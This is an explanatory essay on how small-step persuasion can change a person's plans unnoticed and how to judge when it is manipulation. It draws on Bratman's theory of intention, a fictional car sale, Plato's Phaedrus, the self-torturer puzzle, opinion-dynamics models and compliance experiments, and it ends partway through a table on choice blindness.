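# How persuasion can change a person's plans unnoticed, and how to judge when it is manipulation

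## Intentions, persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Its methods range from plain argument to flattery, nagging and lies. People call some of these methods manipulation, usually as a reproach, but philosophers disagree about which ones count. The question is especially hard when the listener never gives up their original intention. Suppose a woman goes out to buy a cheap car and is persuaded to buy an expensive one. Nobody talked her out of buying a car, and she would say that she did what she set out to do. Judging such a case requires a theory of intention and a vocabulary for the ways one person can influence another.

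### What an intention is

In everyday speech, "I intend to" can mean little more than "I would like to". The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory of intention, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), uses a stricter sense. It treats an intention as a settled commitment to an action, which guides the person's further planning. Even a very strong desire is not yet an intention. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman argues that someone who knows there is no time today to both play basketball and finish a paper can want to do both without being irrational, but would be irrational to intend both.

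Bratman's 1992 paper *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons for having intentions about the future. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance. People also have to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A traveller who has decided to fly home on Sunday can arrange the weekend around the flight, and a spouse can plan to meet the plane.

Once the traveller has decided to fly on Sunday, they stop asking whether to go and start asking how to get from the hotel to the airport. The intention belongs to a *partial plan*, one that still lacks some of its means, timing and limits. The traveller fills it in by stages, and earlier decisions narrow later choices. If the traveller has also arranged to meet an old friend on Sunday afternoon, they can't take the afternoon limousine. They can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and they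 choose between the two by weighing speed and convenience against cost. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility": a person's existing intentions rule out conflicting options before any weighing starts.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built the same idea into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. Their example of a partial plan is a decision to pick up a book at the bookshop, with the route and the choice of credit card left for later. Planning to spend all one's cash at lunch is compatible with this plan, but would conflict with a plan to pay for the book in cash. So the options the filter excludes depend on how much of the plan the person has filled in. They also allowed for a "leaky" filter, which sometimes lets through an option that conflicts with the plan, and argued that a sensible agent needs an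 override, so that an unexpected problem or opportunity can bring an excluded option back for consideration.

The remaining feature is stability. A person who kept reopening every decision would get little use out of deciding, so for Bratman the default is to leave an intention alone. Some discoveries oblige a person to reopen the question (*reconsideration*), above all the discovery that the planned act is impossible. Others only give an occasion for it. Bratman's example is someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected, though still no more than the money at hand. On reconsidering, this person might choose the concert. But reconsidering takes time and disturbs other plans, and the gain from switching may not be enough to justify that. People rarely work this out and instead reconsider or carry on out of habit. Bratman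 counts carrying on as reasonable if the habit serves them well enough over the long run.

Someone can therefore reasonably carry out an intention that they would have dropped if they had stopped to think. A listener who did not stop to think was not necessarily careless, and a persuader who benefits from this is using a habit that people have good reason to keep.

Not everyone accepts Bratman's theory. Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement about what is desirable given present beliefs, which does not bind the person once those beliefs turn out wrong. Bratman replied that the comparison obscures the pressure to keep intentions stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes other objections. Some philosophers still want to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. Others doubt that there is a separate duty to keep one's intentions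 consistent, beyond the reasons for acting one way or another. Also, following a worthwhile habit can sometimes mean doing a bad act, and the habit's value does not obviously make that act rational.

Cariani argues in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that whether intentions reduce to other mental states hardly matters to someone designing an artificial planner, because intentions and mere desires play different roles either way. For the same reason, someone judging whether a sale was manipulative can leave most of this question open.

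### What a persuader can change

A colleague who mentions that the Sunday flight usually leaves late changes one of the traveller's *beliefs*. If the colleague describes Monday's party so well that the traveller longs to go, that changes a *desire*. The traveller may still intend to fly on Sunday, and that *intention* changes only if the traveller decides to stay. The colleague can also change just a *detail* of the intention, by recommending a particular taxi firm.

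In practice these overlap, because persuaders mostly change details by changing beliefs ("that firm is always on time"). A persuader can fill in a detail the listener had left open or replace one the listener had already settled, and the difference is easy to miss. If the traveller had not thought about how to reach the airport, recommending a taxi fills in an open detail. If the traveller had decided to spend no more than £10 on getting there and the taxi costs £40, the same friendly recommendation also replaces that limit.

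### Rational persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate. They describe coercion as limiting someone's options until the only rational choice is the one the coercer wants.

- **Rational persuasion:** "The landlord is inspecting on Friday", where this is true and the other partner can check it.
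- **Coercion:** "Clean it by tonight or I change the locks."
- **Manipulation:** "Your mother is coming to visit", where she is not. This example comes from Susser and colleagues, who treat deception as one form of manipulation.

With the first two, the person on the receiving end usually knows what is going on. The philosopher Joseph Raz contrasted the last two differently. He wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options as they were and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

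The third category, manipulation, is disputed. Not all influence that falls outside rational persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression, and few would call this manipulation, even though one smart outfit is poor evidence of what the person is usually like. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which opens with a man called Irving who has failed to reason a woman called Tonya out of her plan. It lists ten other tactics he could try, including charming her, exaggerating, nagging, making her feel guilty, and making her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his. Any of these could reasonably be called manipulation, yet they have little in common on the surface. Exaggeration misleads Tonya, for example, while nagging is obvious and misleads nobody. Definitions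 of manipulation therefore differ, with some based on hidden influence, some on trickery and some on pressure.

### Two questions for a judge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation distinguishes the identification question, whether an influence is manipulation, from the evaluation question, whether the influence is wrong. People tend to merge the two because "he manipulated me" is normally an accusation.

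Whether an act is manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions. In a later version of the story, Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb and Irving is an interrogator. If he tricks her into revealing where it is, he has clearly manipulated her, but he also seems to have been justified. In a much milder case, Susser and colleagues allow that a cafeteria that places healthy food at eye level may well be manipulating its customers, and that the benefit may be worth it. A threat at gunpoint, by contrast, is wrong but isn't manipulation.

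Still, an answer to one question limits the answers to the other. Someone who counts everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and adds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that wearing a suit to an interview is wrong. Defining manipulation as *wrongful* influence does not help either, because calling an act manipulation then can't be evidence that it was wrong. The philosopher Allen Wood argues against such definitions because he thinks a moral argument should point to facts about what someone did.

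### Ana's car

In this fictional case, Ana intends to buy a used car for commuting, for at most £8,000. The salesman never disputes her intention. He discusses one detail at a time, and each choice he recommends adds about 19% to the total so far. The percentages are equal to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Detail | What Ana agrees to | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| (her plan) | a used car for commuting | £8,000 at most |
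| Age | three years old instead of eight | £9,520 |
| Safety | a model with automatic braking | £11,329 |
| Size | an estate instead of a hatchback | £13,481 |
| Finance | a five-year loan instead of cash | £16,043 |
| Warranty | extended cover | £19,091 |

She signs for £8,000 × 1.19⁵, or about £19,100, which is nearly 2.4 times her original limit. When a friend asks, she says she went out to buy a used car for work and bought one.

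Most of that is right. The car's age, safety equipment and size were open details, as were the finance and the warranty, and anyone carrying out a partial plan has to fill in such details. But the spending limit was not open, and the first recommendation exceeded it. On Bratman's theory, a car at £9,520 should either have failed the filter or have triggered an override, so that Ana asked herself whether to spend more. Neither happened, and the limit kept failing to rule out further increases because each total was fairly close to the one before it and nobody went back to the first. Cariani distinguishes reconsidering an intention, which reopens the question, from revising it, which alters the plan once the person has chosen something new. Ana revised her intention without reconsidering it. This pattern is *small-step influence*, a series of changes that are each slight compared with the last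 position but add up to a large change from the first.

The salesman might say that people name a rough figure when they walk into a showroom and then find out what cars cost. Whether that answers the complaint depends on how firm the £8,000 was. Bratman's theory suggests checking whether Ana had built other plans around it, as people do with things they have settled. If she had set aside the rest of her savings for a course in the autumn, the limit was part of her plan, but the salesman has a point if she had just picked the number on the bus.

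The sale can go four ways. The cars and the prices are the same each time.

- **(a)** Everything the salesman tells her is true, and Ana knows that he earns commission on the total.
- **(b)** Everything he tells her is true, but he hides the commission and she takes him for a neutral adviser.
- **(c)** As in (a), except that one claim is false. He tells her that the lender insists on the extended warranty, and it does not.
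- **(d)** As in (a), except that he gets his way by open nagging and guilt. Whenever she hesitates he asks again, and he reminds her that he has given up his lunch break for her.

The outcome is the same in every case, so any difference in the verdicts must come from how he brought it about. He says nothing false in (b) and hides nothing in (d). The lie in (c) is the most obvious fault, but it accounts for only the last £3,048, because true statements had already brought her to £16,043.

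It would be natural to begin by asking whether the salesman manipulated her. That is a poor place to start. The word brings its reproach along before anyone has looked at the facts, and since the definitions disagree about which facts count, a judge who picks one early may never look for the others. The better order is this:

1. What changed: a belief, a desire, the intention itself or a detail of it? And how far is the result from Ana's first position, as opposed to the step before?
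2. Could she have noticed?
3. How open was the salesman's *aim*, meaning what he was trying to bring about? It was open if she recognised it and he meant her to.
4. Which definitions of manipulation does the influence fit?
5. Was it wrong?

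## Tracing how a plan is moved in small steps

Plato gave an early account of moving people by small steps. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates says that if you take listeners from one thing to its opposite by small steps, you are "more likely to escape detection than if you proceed by leaps and bounds" (Harold Fowler's 1914 translation). He doesn't explain why small steps should go unnoticed. There are at least three explanations, and Ana's salesman could have relied on all of them.

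### What Socrates does to Phaedrus

At this point in the dialogue Phaedrus believes that a good speaker needs to know only what will seem true to the audience. Socrates wants to bring him round to the opposite view, that a good speaker needs to know the truth. His argument has six steps:

1. Deception is easier between things that differ a little than between things that differ a lot.
2. A speaker who moves to the opposite by small steps is more likely to go unnoticed.
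3. So anyone who wants to deceive others, without falling for deception themselves, must know exactly how things resemble and differ from each other.
4. Nobody who is ignorant of the truth about a thing can judge how closely other things resemble it.
5. People who hold false beliefs slipped into them through resemblances.
6. So nobody can master this way of leading people, or reliably escape it, without knowing what each thing really is.

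Moore (2013), in *Deception and Knowledge in the Phaedrus*, argues that the third step does not follow. To find steps that a listener will let pass, a speaker has to know what the listener believes, as Phaedrus thought all along. The third step instead requires the speaker to know how things really are, and Socrates gives no reason for the change. Phaedrus would probably have objected if Socrates had put this to him directly, but he accepts it because it sounds so much like what he has just agreed to. On Moore's reading, Socrates deliberately uses the method they are discussing to lead Phaedrus to the opposite of his first opinion, to show him how easily reasoning that seems rigorous can carry him along.

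Other scholars take the argument at face value. Werner (2010), in *Rhetoric and Philosophy in Plato's Phaedrus*, reads it as showing that even a deceiver needs the truth, and quotes a defence by John Cooper. Cooper argues that the features people treat as signs of wrongdoing usually resemble wrongdoing, so someone who knows what wrongdoing is will be best placed to find them. Moore replies that such knowledge may be useful to a speaker, but Socrates said it was necessary. That reply seems right. Moore's claim about Socrates' motive is harder to establish, because Socrates never tells Phaedrus that he has fooled him, and Moore has to argue from hints in the text. But the gap at the argument's third step exists whatever Socrates intended.

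Moore also notices that the first step measures how far the listener ends up from where they started, while the second measures the size of each move in between. Someone judging a case needs both measurements, and also needs to ask to whom a move looks small. Ana's salesman could know little about cars as long as he knew what Ana would treat as close enough to what she had already accepted.

Moore lists some defences. A listener can stop listening, decline to agree, or test each step against what they already believe. Testing works well when a step is false, but it helps less when every step is acceptable on its own.

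### Filling in the gaps of a plan

The simplest way to change someone's plan is to fill in the parts they haven't decided. People often welcome the help, and a suggestion that fits the plan gives them no reason to reconsider it.

Suppose a man intends to give something to charity this year but hasn't chosen a cause or an amount. A fundraiser suggests animal welfare, then a particular shelter, then a monthly payment, then £30 a month. Each suggestion fits his intention, and by the end he has committed to £360 a year. He might have given £50 if he had decided alone. Comparing the suggestions with his plan could not have alerted him, because the plan included no amount for them to conflict with.

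Each detail that a person accepts also affects which later options look sensible. If the salesman had begun by offering Ana a five-year loan, she would have had no use for it, because she planned to pay cash for a car costing £8,000 or less. After she agreed to an estate car at £13,481, her cash no longer covered the price. The loan then looked like a way to carry out her plan, but the salesman had already changed that plan. A list of everything Ana agreed to would therefore need to show the order of the steps to explain why the loan came to look sensible.

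This route fully explains the fundraiser's success but only part of Ana's case, because she did have a figure and the first recommendation exceeded it.

### Comparing each step with the last one

A person can keep going past a limit if they measure each step from where they now stand. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined an extreme case in which a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. White (2015) quotes the details in *The Problem of Self-Torture*. The device has settings from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the man may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he may never turn it down. He cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next, so every week it seems sensible to take the money. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million and is in such pain that he would give it all back to turn the device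 off.

At the start of each week, the man can try out different settings and compare them, so he knows what the high ones feel like. He gets into trouble because he prefers each setting to the one before but also prefers the first to the last. If he only compares neighbouring settings, he never finds a reason to stop.

One reply, which Quinn and Bratman both favoured, is that the self-torturer should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. For Quinn, a reasonable plan still binds the person who made it if it correctly anticipated the facts. Bratman appeals to regret. Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, retells his example of a woman who wants one beer with dinner and a good book afterwards. During dinner she always prefers a second beer, but she should stick to one because she knows that this preference will pass and that she will regret missing out on the book. Bratman thinks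 the self-torturer is in a similar position, because if he breaks his plan to stop, he has little reason to think that he will keep to any later one.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, doubt this. Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25, changes her mind when she gets there, and stops at 26. She has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. A rational person also has every reason to expect to stop somewhere short of agony. Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake in going all the way lies in the whole series of choices, and not necessarily in any one of them. They compare her situation to writing a book. Reading one more newspaper article instead of working won't stop anybody finishing a book, but someone who always reads one more will never finish. A life reasonably free of pain is the same kind of project,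 because the self-torturer has to stop in time but not at any particular setting.

If they are right, someone judging Ana's purchase may find no single step at which she went wrong. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider an opposing proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which the self-torturer labels each setting many times during a trial period. Since the first and last settings feel so different, some neighbouring pair must differ in how often she calls it "moderately painful", perhaps 3.7% of the time for one and 4% for the next. She therefore has evidence that the next setting is worse, and at some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that she may reasonably care only about how she feels now, and that the puzzle remains even if she can barely feel each increase. Elson raises a different objection in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague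 Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*. The sorites is the old puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, though removing all of them does. Elson argues that if vague projects are only further examples of that puzzle, they give no reason to change the theory of rational choice, and that Tenenbaum and Raffman fail to show that the self-torturer is different.

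White also objects that the stopping-point reply explains what went wrong only for people who had a stopping point. A self-torturer who never made a plan, trusted himself to stop in time and ended up at 1,000 has broken no plan, yet he has plainly made a mistake. White instead judges his choices by the plan or plans he could reasonably have made at the outset, whether or not he made one.

This is useful outside the thought experiment because many listeners never name a limit. The man who gave to charity had no figure in mind, but one can still ask what he could reasonably have decided to give before he met the fundraiser. The answer will usually be a range, and more open to dispute than a figure he had written down, so a judge should give it less weight.

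Ana did have a stopping point. Under Quinn's condition, whether it still bound her depends on what she learned along the way. If the salesman truthfully told her that eight-year-old cars of that model often need a new gearbox, she learned something her plan had not allowed for. The availability of an extended warranty is a much weaker reason to spend another £3,048.

How much Ana knew about the later steps also matters. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an "amnesiac self-torturer", who forgets each earlier stage, believes that his pain comes from an accidental injury, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems perfectly rational in taking the money every time, though he ends up in the same agony as the others. Ana falls somewhere between him and Quinn's original self-torturer. She remembered her £8,000 and could have looked back at it, but she did not know that four more recommendations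 would follow the first.

### Listeners who ignore distant positions

The third explanation is that people may refuse even to consider a position that is too far from their own. Researchers who simulate how opinions spread have a simple model of this, called *bounded confidence*. Give the listener's opinion a number, *x*, and the message another number, *m*. The listener takes the message seriously only if it lies within a distance ε of *x*. If it does, the listener moves part of the way towards it:

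x(new) = x + μ(m − x) if |m − x| ≤ ε; otherwise x(new) = x.

Here μ is the share of the gap that the listener closes. Suppose a listener is at 20 and a persuader wants to bring them to 80, with ε = 10 and μ = 0.5. A message at 80 is 60 points away, so the listener ignores it no matter how often the persuader repeats it. A message at 30 is just close enough and moves the listener to 25, where a message at 35 is also close enough. If the persuader always speaks ten points ahead, the listener moves five points each time and reaches 80 after 60 ÷ 5 = 12 messages.

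| Message | Listener before | Persuader's stated position | Listener after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 2 | 25 | 35 | 30 |
| 6 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 11 | 70 | 80 | 75 |
| 12 | 75 | 85 | 80 |

The persuader states the position they actually want, 80, only once, in the eleventh message. The listener moves halfway towards it from 75 and stops at 77.5, so the twelfth message has to state a position above 80. If the persuader refuses to go beyond 80, the listener gets closer with every message but never reaches 80.

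*Optimal Opinion Control* (Hegselmann, König and colleagues, 2014) studies this from the persuader's side. In its model, listeners average their own opinion with every other opinion close enough to it, so with one listener and one persuader, μ is exactly 0.5. The paper's "campaign problem" has eleven voters, who start evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and also influence one another. A campaigner can state one opinion per round and tries to get as many voters as possible to finish between 0.375 and 0.625. The voters ignore any opinion more than 0.15 away from their own.

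This turned out to be surprisingly difficult. Without campaigning, three of the eleven voters are in the target range. The campaigner can get at most six there in six rounds, and all eleven in ten. For seven, eight and nine rounds, Hegselmann and colleagues could show only that the best result was between eight and eleven. They saw no obvious pattern in the best campaigns, and the opening rounds of the best ten-round plan were not generally the best shorter plan. One campaign they found early on seemed to win ten voters, but won only four when they recalculated it without rounding errors.

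In the model, leading one listener by small steps is easy, but steering a group whose members talk to each other takes careful calculation. Ana was alone with the salesman. A friend who kept mentioning £8,000 would have made his job harder, at least if Ana had listened to the friend.

Small steps also have an advantage only when listeners ignore opinions beyond a cut-off. Hegselmann and colleagues compare bounded confidence with an older model in which listeners give every opinion a fixed weight, however distant it is. If that weight is one half, a persuader who keeps repeating "80" moves the listener from 20 to 50, then to 65, then to 72.5. Three small steps would have brought the same listener only to 35. A persuader who expects listeners to consider the real proposal therefore loses time by going gradually. Anyone judging whether the persuasion is manipulative thus has a reason to ask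 why the persuader went slowly, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a complicated subject.

The campaigner in the model also says whatever will have the desired effect, whether or not they believe it, and the voters take it as a sincere opinion. Hegselmann and colleagues consider a rule that a campaigner may state only opinions close to their own. Under this rule, the persuader in the example above, who believes 80 and may say nothing below 70, couldn't reach a listener at 20 at all. But Hegselmann and colleagues doubt that anyone would demand complete sincerity, since people often help someone else think by putting forward an argument they don't share.

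The model leaves out most of what happens when people talk. It represents an opinion as a single number and does not include reasons, so a good argument and a bad one have the same effect if the opinions they support are equally far from the listener's. Its listeners never wonder what the persuader wants, get annoyed, or become more or less open during the conversation. They have opinions but no intentions, so they have nothing that works as a commitment. Hegselmann and colleagues call it "only an artificial society". It shows that small steps can succeed where one large step fails, given a certain kind of listener, but it is no evidence that Ana, or anyone else, was that kind of listener.

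The most important omission here is the listener's memory. Suppose the listener also rejects any message more than ten points from where they started. They will then reject every message beyond 30, so they never move past 30 however many messages arrive, and the campaign fails.

### How to trace a case

A judge can make that comparison afterwards on the listener's behalf:

1. Write down the listener's first intention. Note which details were settled, which were open and which were vague.
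2. List the steps in order. For each one, record what the persuader proposed, which detail it changed, what reason the persuader gave and what the listener learned.
3. Compare the last position with the first.
4. Ask which step the listener would have refused if someone had shown them the whole path at the start.

The first entry needs the most care, because people tend to misremember what they wanted as closer to what they got. Ana already describes her purchase as "a used car for work", leaving out the price. A message to a friend, a budget or a search history from before the conversation is better evidence than her memory. Her first entry would be a used car for commuting, with a settled limit of £8,000 and the age, safety equipment and size still open. She also expected to pay cash, but perhaps only because she had never thought about borrowing.

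The second and third entries can go side by side.

| Step | Added to the last total | Total above her £8,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Age | £1,520 | £1,520 |
| Safety | £1,809 | £3,329 |
| Size | £2,152 | £5,481 |
| Finance | £2,562 | £8,043 |
| Warranty | £3,048 | £11,091 |

In the showroom, Ana compared each price with the one before it, as shown in the middle column. The increases seemed equal because each was 19% of the previous price, but they were growing in pounds, and the last was twice the first. The right-hand column shows what she would have seen if she had kept comparing with £8,000. By the fourth step, the increases added up to the price of a second car of the kind she had come to buy.

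The table leaves out the reasons, and the judge should add them. In the version where the salesman lies about the lender, the false statement belongs only in the warranty row. In the version where he nags her, some rows will contain no reason, only the fact that he asked again.

The fourth entry is the least certain because it is a guess about something that never happened. It is also easy to misread. Suppose Ana says she would have refused the three-year-old car. She may mean that £9,520 was already too much, in which case the step was unacceptable to her and she failed to notice. Or she may mean that £9,520 was fine in itself, but that she would have walked out if she had known it was the first of five increases, in which case her objection is to the whole series.

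She may also be unable to name a step. Someone who would happily have paid for any two of the five extras, but not for all of them, has no single extra to point to. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, she can coherently answer that no one step was the problem. The judge can then ask where she would have stopped, and accept a range.

It helps to put the answer in pounds. If Ana, shown the whole list, would have added only the automatic braking, she would have paid £9,520. She actually paid £19,091, so £9,571 of the price depended on her not seeing the path. If she would have stayed at £8,000, the figure is £11,091. If she would have bought the same car anyway, the figure is zero and her complaint is much weaker, although she may still have a complaint about a lie.

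Ana's own word is weak evidence for any of these, because she has a motive to say she would have refused if she regrets the purchase, and that she would have agreed if she likes the car. What she did before the sale is more reliable evidence. If she walked past a row of cars marked £19,000 on her way in, or turned down a similar one online the week before, that suggests she would have refused the whole path. If she had been reading reviews of new estate cars, that suggests the £8,000 was never very firm.

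A large sum at the end of this exercise does not show manipulation, because honest teachers also work by small steps. A mathematics teacher takes a child from counting apples to solving equations, and starts each lesson from what the child already accepts. A child shown the final examination on the first day might well refuse to begin. The trace of a good education would therefore have a distant end point, many slight steps and perhaps an early step that the pupil would have refused. Hegselmann and colleagues similarly point out that public health officials who want to persuade parents to accept the measles vaccine have to ask whom to approach first and what might convince them, just as any other campaigner does.

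A pupil can usually go back over the steps and check them, which Ana could not easily do in the showroom. Moore thinks Socrates left Phaedrus able to do this too. Socrates described the trick while performing it, warned Phaedrus elsewhere in the conversation not to accept claims untested, and set the argument apart from the rest of their talk so that it would be easy to remember. Phaedrus, who liked to learn speeches by heart, had the rest of the day to find the third step.

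## Checking whether people notice small changes

Ana, the self-torturer and the listener who moves from 20 to 80 are invented. To find out which changes real people miss or accept, some psychologists make a favour more demanding after a person has agreed to it. Others secretly alter a person's survey answers and hand the form back.

In this research, "not noticing" can mean three different things, which writers often don't distinguish. A person can *miss the change*, believing that their position is the same as before. They can *miss the influence*, knowing that their position has moved but not that somebody else moved it. Or they can *misjudge their reasons*, sincerely giving a false explanation of what they did. Suppose Ana knows that she is £11,000 over her limit and that the salesman talked her into it, so she has missed neither the change nor the influence. She has still misjudged her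 reasons if she thinks the safety equipment convinced her, when really she was too embarrassed to keep refusing.

### Asking for something small first

In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser phoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked a few questions about the soap they used at home. Three days later they asked the same women to let five or six men spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every product in the house. About 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who heard only the second request. Psychologists call this the *foot-in-the-door effect*.

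Later estimates are more modest. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, pooled earlier experiments and found a correlation of only 0.17, even under the best conditions. The effect also occurred only with prosocial topics, such as helping a charity. Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, combined 37 results from experiments with prosocial requests. A small first request raised later helping by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers are spread), with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.59. On the same scale, the 1984 correlation is about 0.35. Individual results vary widely, and *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* reports that some studies, including one on blood donation, did not reproduce the expected commitment.

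The usual explanation is self-perception. After agreeing to a small favour, people conclude that they are helpful, and then act accordingly. If so, a more demanding first favour should work better, because it is stronger evidence of helpfulness, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* reports no such pattern. The explanation also fits poorly with Ferguson and colleagues' finding that, outside foot-in-the-door experiments, doing, recalling or imagining a good deed had almost no average effect on later good deeds, even though it should also make people think of themselves as helpful.

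Other results support the idea that people infer something about themselves from a small first request. In *Self-concept clarity and the foot-in-the-door procedure*, such a request made people more likely to join a food drive for the homeless if they had a clear idea of who they were, and less likely if they didn't. *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique*, a field experiment, found the self-inference explanation viable but raised reservations about the strict self-perception version.

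A rival explanation is that people dislike being inconsistent. Some of the evidence for this comes from cognitive dissonance experiments, in which people who freely argue for something they oppose then become more favourable to it. The largest multi-laboratory attempt to repeat this result failed, as Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues discuss in *When replication fails* (2024). They agree that the failure does not disprove dissonance theory, because it concerns only one of the theory's main experimental designs.

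Foot-in-the-door experiments cannot show whether people notice a change in their plans, because participants had no existing plan about the second request. That request is also openly larger than the first. People may well not notice that the first request influenced their answer to the second, but the researchers measured only one-off agreement. The effect is more relevant to the fundraiser, who asked for a good cause, than to a car showroom.

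### Raising the price after agreement

The *low-ball technique* is closer to Ana's case because the person has already decided. A car dealer agrees a price with a customer, then pretends to discover that the owner would lose money on it and that the car costs $500 more. In 1978, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested the idea by phoning students to invite them to take part in an experiment. The caller told some students at once that it began at seven in the morning. The others heard this only after agreeing, and were then asked whether they would still come. Of the students who heard the time late, 18 out of 34 turned up, compared with 7 out of 29 who heard it at the start.

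Burger and Caputo (2015), in *The low-ball compliance procedure*, combined 19 published studies with 1,749 participants. When the requester made the terms worse after people had agreed, 53.7% accepted the new terms, compared with 32.6% of people who heard those terms from the start. The gap is large enough to matter in car sales, though a search limited to published papers will miss unpublished failures.

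The students had decided to take part, and most kept to that decision after the terms got worse. At first sight, this is good evidence for Bratman's claim that people leave their intentions alone once they have formed them. Cialdini and colleagues similarly attributed the effect to people's commitment to the action. They found the effect only when people had been free to refuse the first request.

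Burger and Petty (1981) proposed a second explanation, that people feel committed to the person who asked. In two of their experiments, the effect shrank or disappeared when somebody else announced the higher price. A change of messenger should not have mattered so much if people were carrying out a settled intention. A third explanation is that people want to avoid looking mean or insincere. Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some participants before they could answer the first request. These participants accepted the higher price less often than those who had said yes aloud. This fits a worry about appearances, but it also fits both kinds of commitment, since saying yes aloud tends to strengthen a commitment. Burger and Caputo conclude that all three processes probably contribute.

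Everyone in these experiments notices the change, because the requester announces it. People may still miss the influence if they think the new price is bad luck, and they may misjudge their reasons if they think they acted out of enthusiasm when they were being polite. The studies can't settle either point, because researchers ran most of them in ordinary settings with people who didn't know they were in an experiment, and so collected little about what those people were thinking.

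The low-ball technique is still the best available test of whether people keep an intention when the terms get worse. All three explanations would apply to Ana, who dealt with one salesman throughout and agreed to each item in person, but they imply different remedies. A new salesman might have helped her if she felt she owed something to the first one, but not if she was committed to buying a car that day.

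### How large a step people accept

Social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland developed in the 1950s and 1960s, treats an attitude as a range of positions. A person finds some positions acceptable (the *latitude of acceptance*), rejects others, and has no firm view on the rest. They judge what others say against their own position, so a message near it seems closer than it is, and a distant one seems further away. This is one reason a person might miss a change. Ana, for example, could hear "£9,520" as more or less what she had in mind. The bounded-confidence model also has a cut-off, but it assumes that listeners perceive the distance accurately.

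Burger and Caputo suggest that the first price in a low-ball experiment works as an anchor of this kind. Wang, Brownstein and Katzev (1989) found results consistent with that. They asked people to donate to the American Cancer Society. If someone agreed, they asked for more money for a special programme, to bring the total to $2. They asked a control group for $2 in a single request.

| First request | Rise to reach $2 | Gave $2 |
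|---|---|---|
| $2 | none | 26.3% |
| $1.50 | 33% | 40.5% |
| $1 | 100% | 18.9% |
| 50 cents | 300% | 10.8% |

Only the smallest rise did better than asking for $2 outright, and with 37 or 38 people in each group, the gap between 40.5% and 26.3% could easily be due to chance. Burger and Caputo found a similar pattern when they sorted the studies with measurable costs by the size of the increase. Low-balling did no better than an honest first request when the cost rose by at least half (27.6% against 35.5%, not a statistically significant difference). It seemed to help when the cost rose by less than half (60.3% against 47.6%), but this result rests on only two comparisons. They also offer a rival explanation, *reactance*, in which people push back when they suspect a trick, and a large rise looks more like a trick than a small one. No study has tested directly whether anchors or reactance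 produce the pattern.

Each of Ana's steps added 19%, well within the range where low-balling seems to work, but the whole increase, from £8,000 to £19,091, was 139%, a size at which it seems to fail. If her anchor moved to each new price as she accepted it, small steps could have led her to accept a total increase that she would have refused in one step. If it stayed at £8,000, the estate car was already 69% above it, and she should have balked at the third recommendation. These experiments don't show which of the two happens, because the basic low-ball procedure raises the price only once. There is fairly good evidence that people accept one small increase, but it doesn't show that a series of them will take someone past a limit.

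### Defending answers they never gave

Unlike these techniques, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues' experiments on what they call *choice blindness* hid the change itself. In the original study, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People objected in only 13% of cases. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) reversed two of people's answers to a survey on moral questions. They found that 69% of participants failed to detect at least one of the reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said.

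A later study, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013), measured Swedish voters' intentions. It had usable results from 160 people, recruited during the last stretch of the 2010 election campaign. Participants marked how they meant to vote on a 100 mm line running from the left-wing coalition to the right-wing one. They then rated 12 statements on which the coalitions disagreed, such as "Gasoline taxes should be increased".

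For 113 of the participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over their own. This changed an average of 6.8 answers per person, by an average of 36 points out of 100. The experimenter then asked each person to explain some of the altered answers, added up the answers to see which coalition they favoured, and asked again how the person would vote. The other 47 people went through the same procedure with their real answers.

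When participants had to explain an altered answer, they corrected it 22% of the time. They accepted the rest, often giving well-informed arguments for them. For 92% of the group, the final total still favoured the wrong side, and all of these people endorsed it as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 15.9 mm towards the altered result, compared with 1.7 mm in the control group, even though the experimenters never argued for anything. People with more lopsided altered totals tended to move further, as one would expect if they treated the form as evidence of what they thought.

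| Voting intention before and after | Share of the 113 |
|---|---|
| Switched from one coalition to the other | 10% |
| Supported a coalition, then undecided | 19% |
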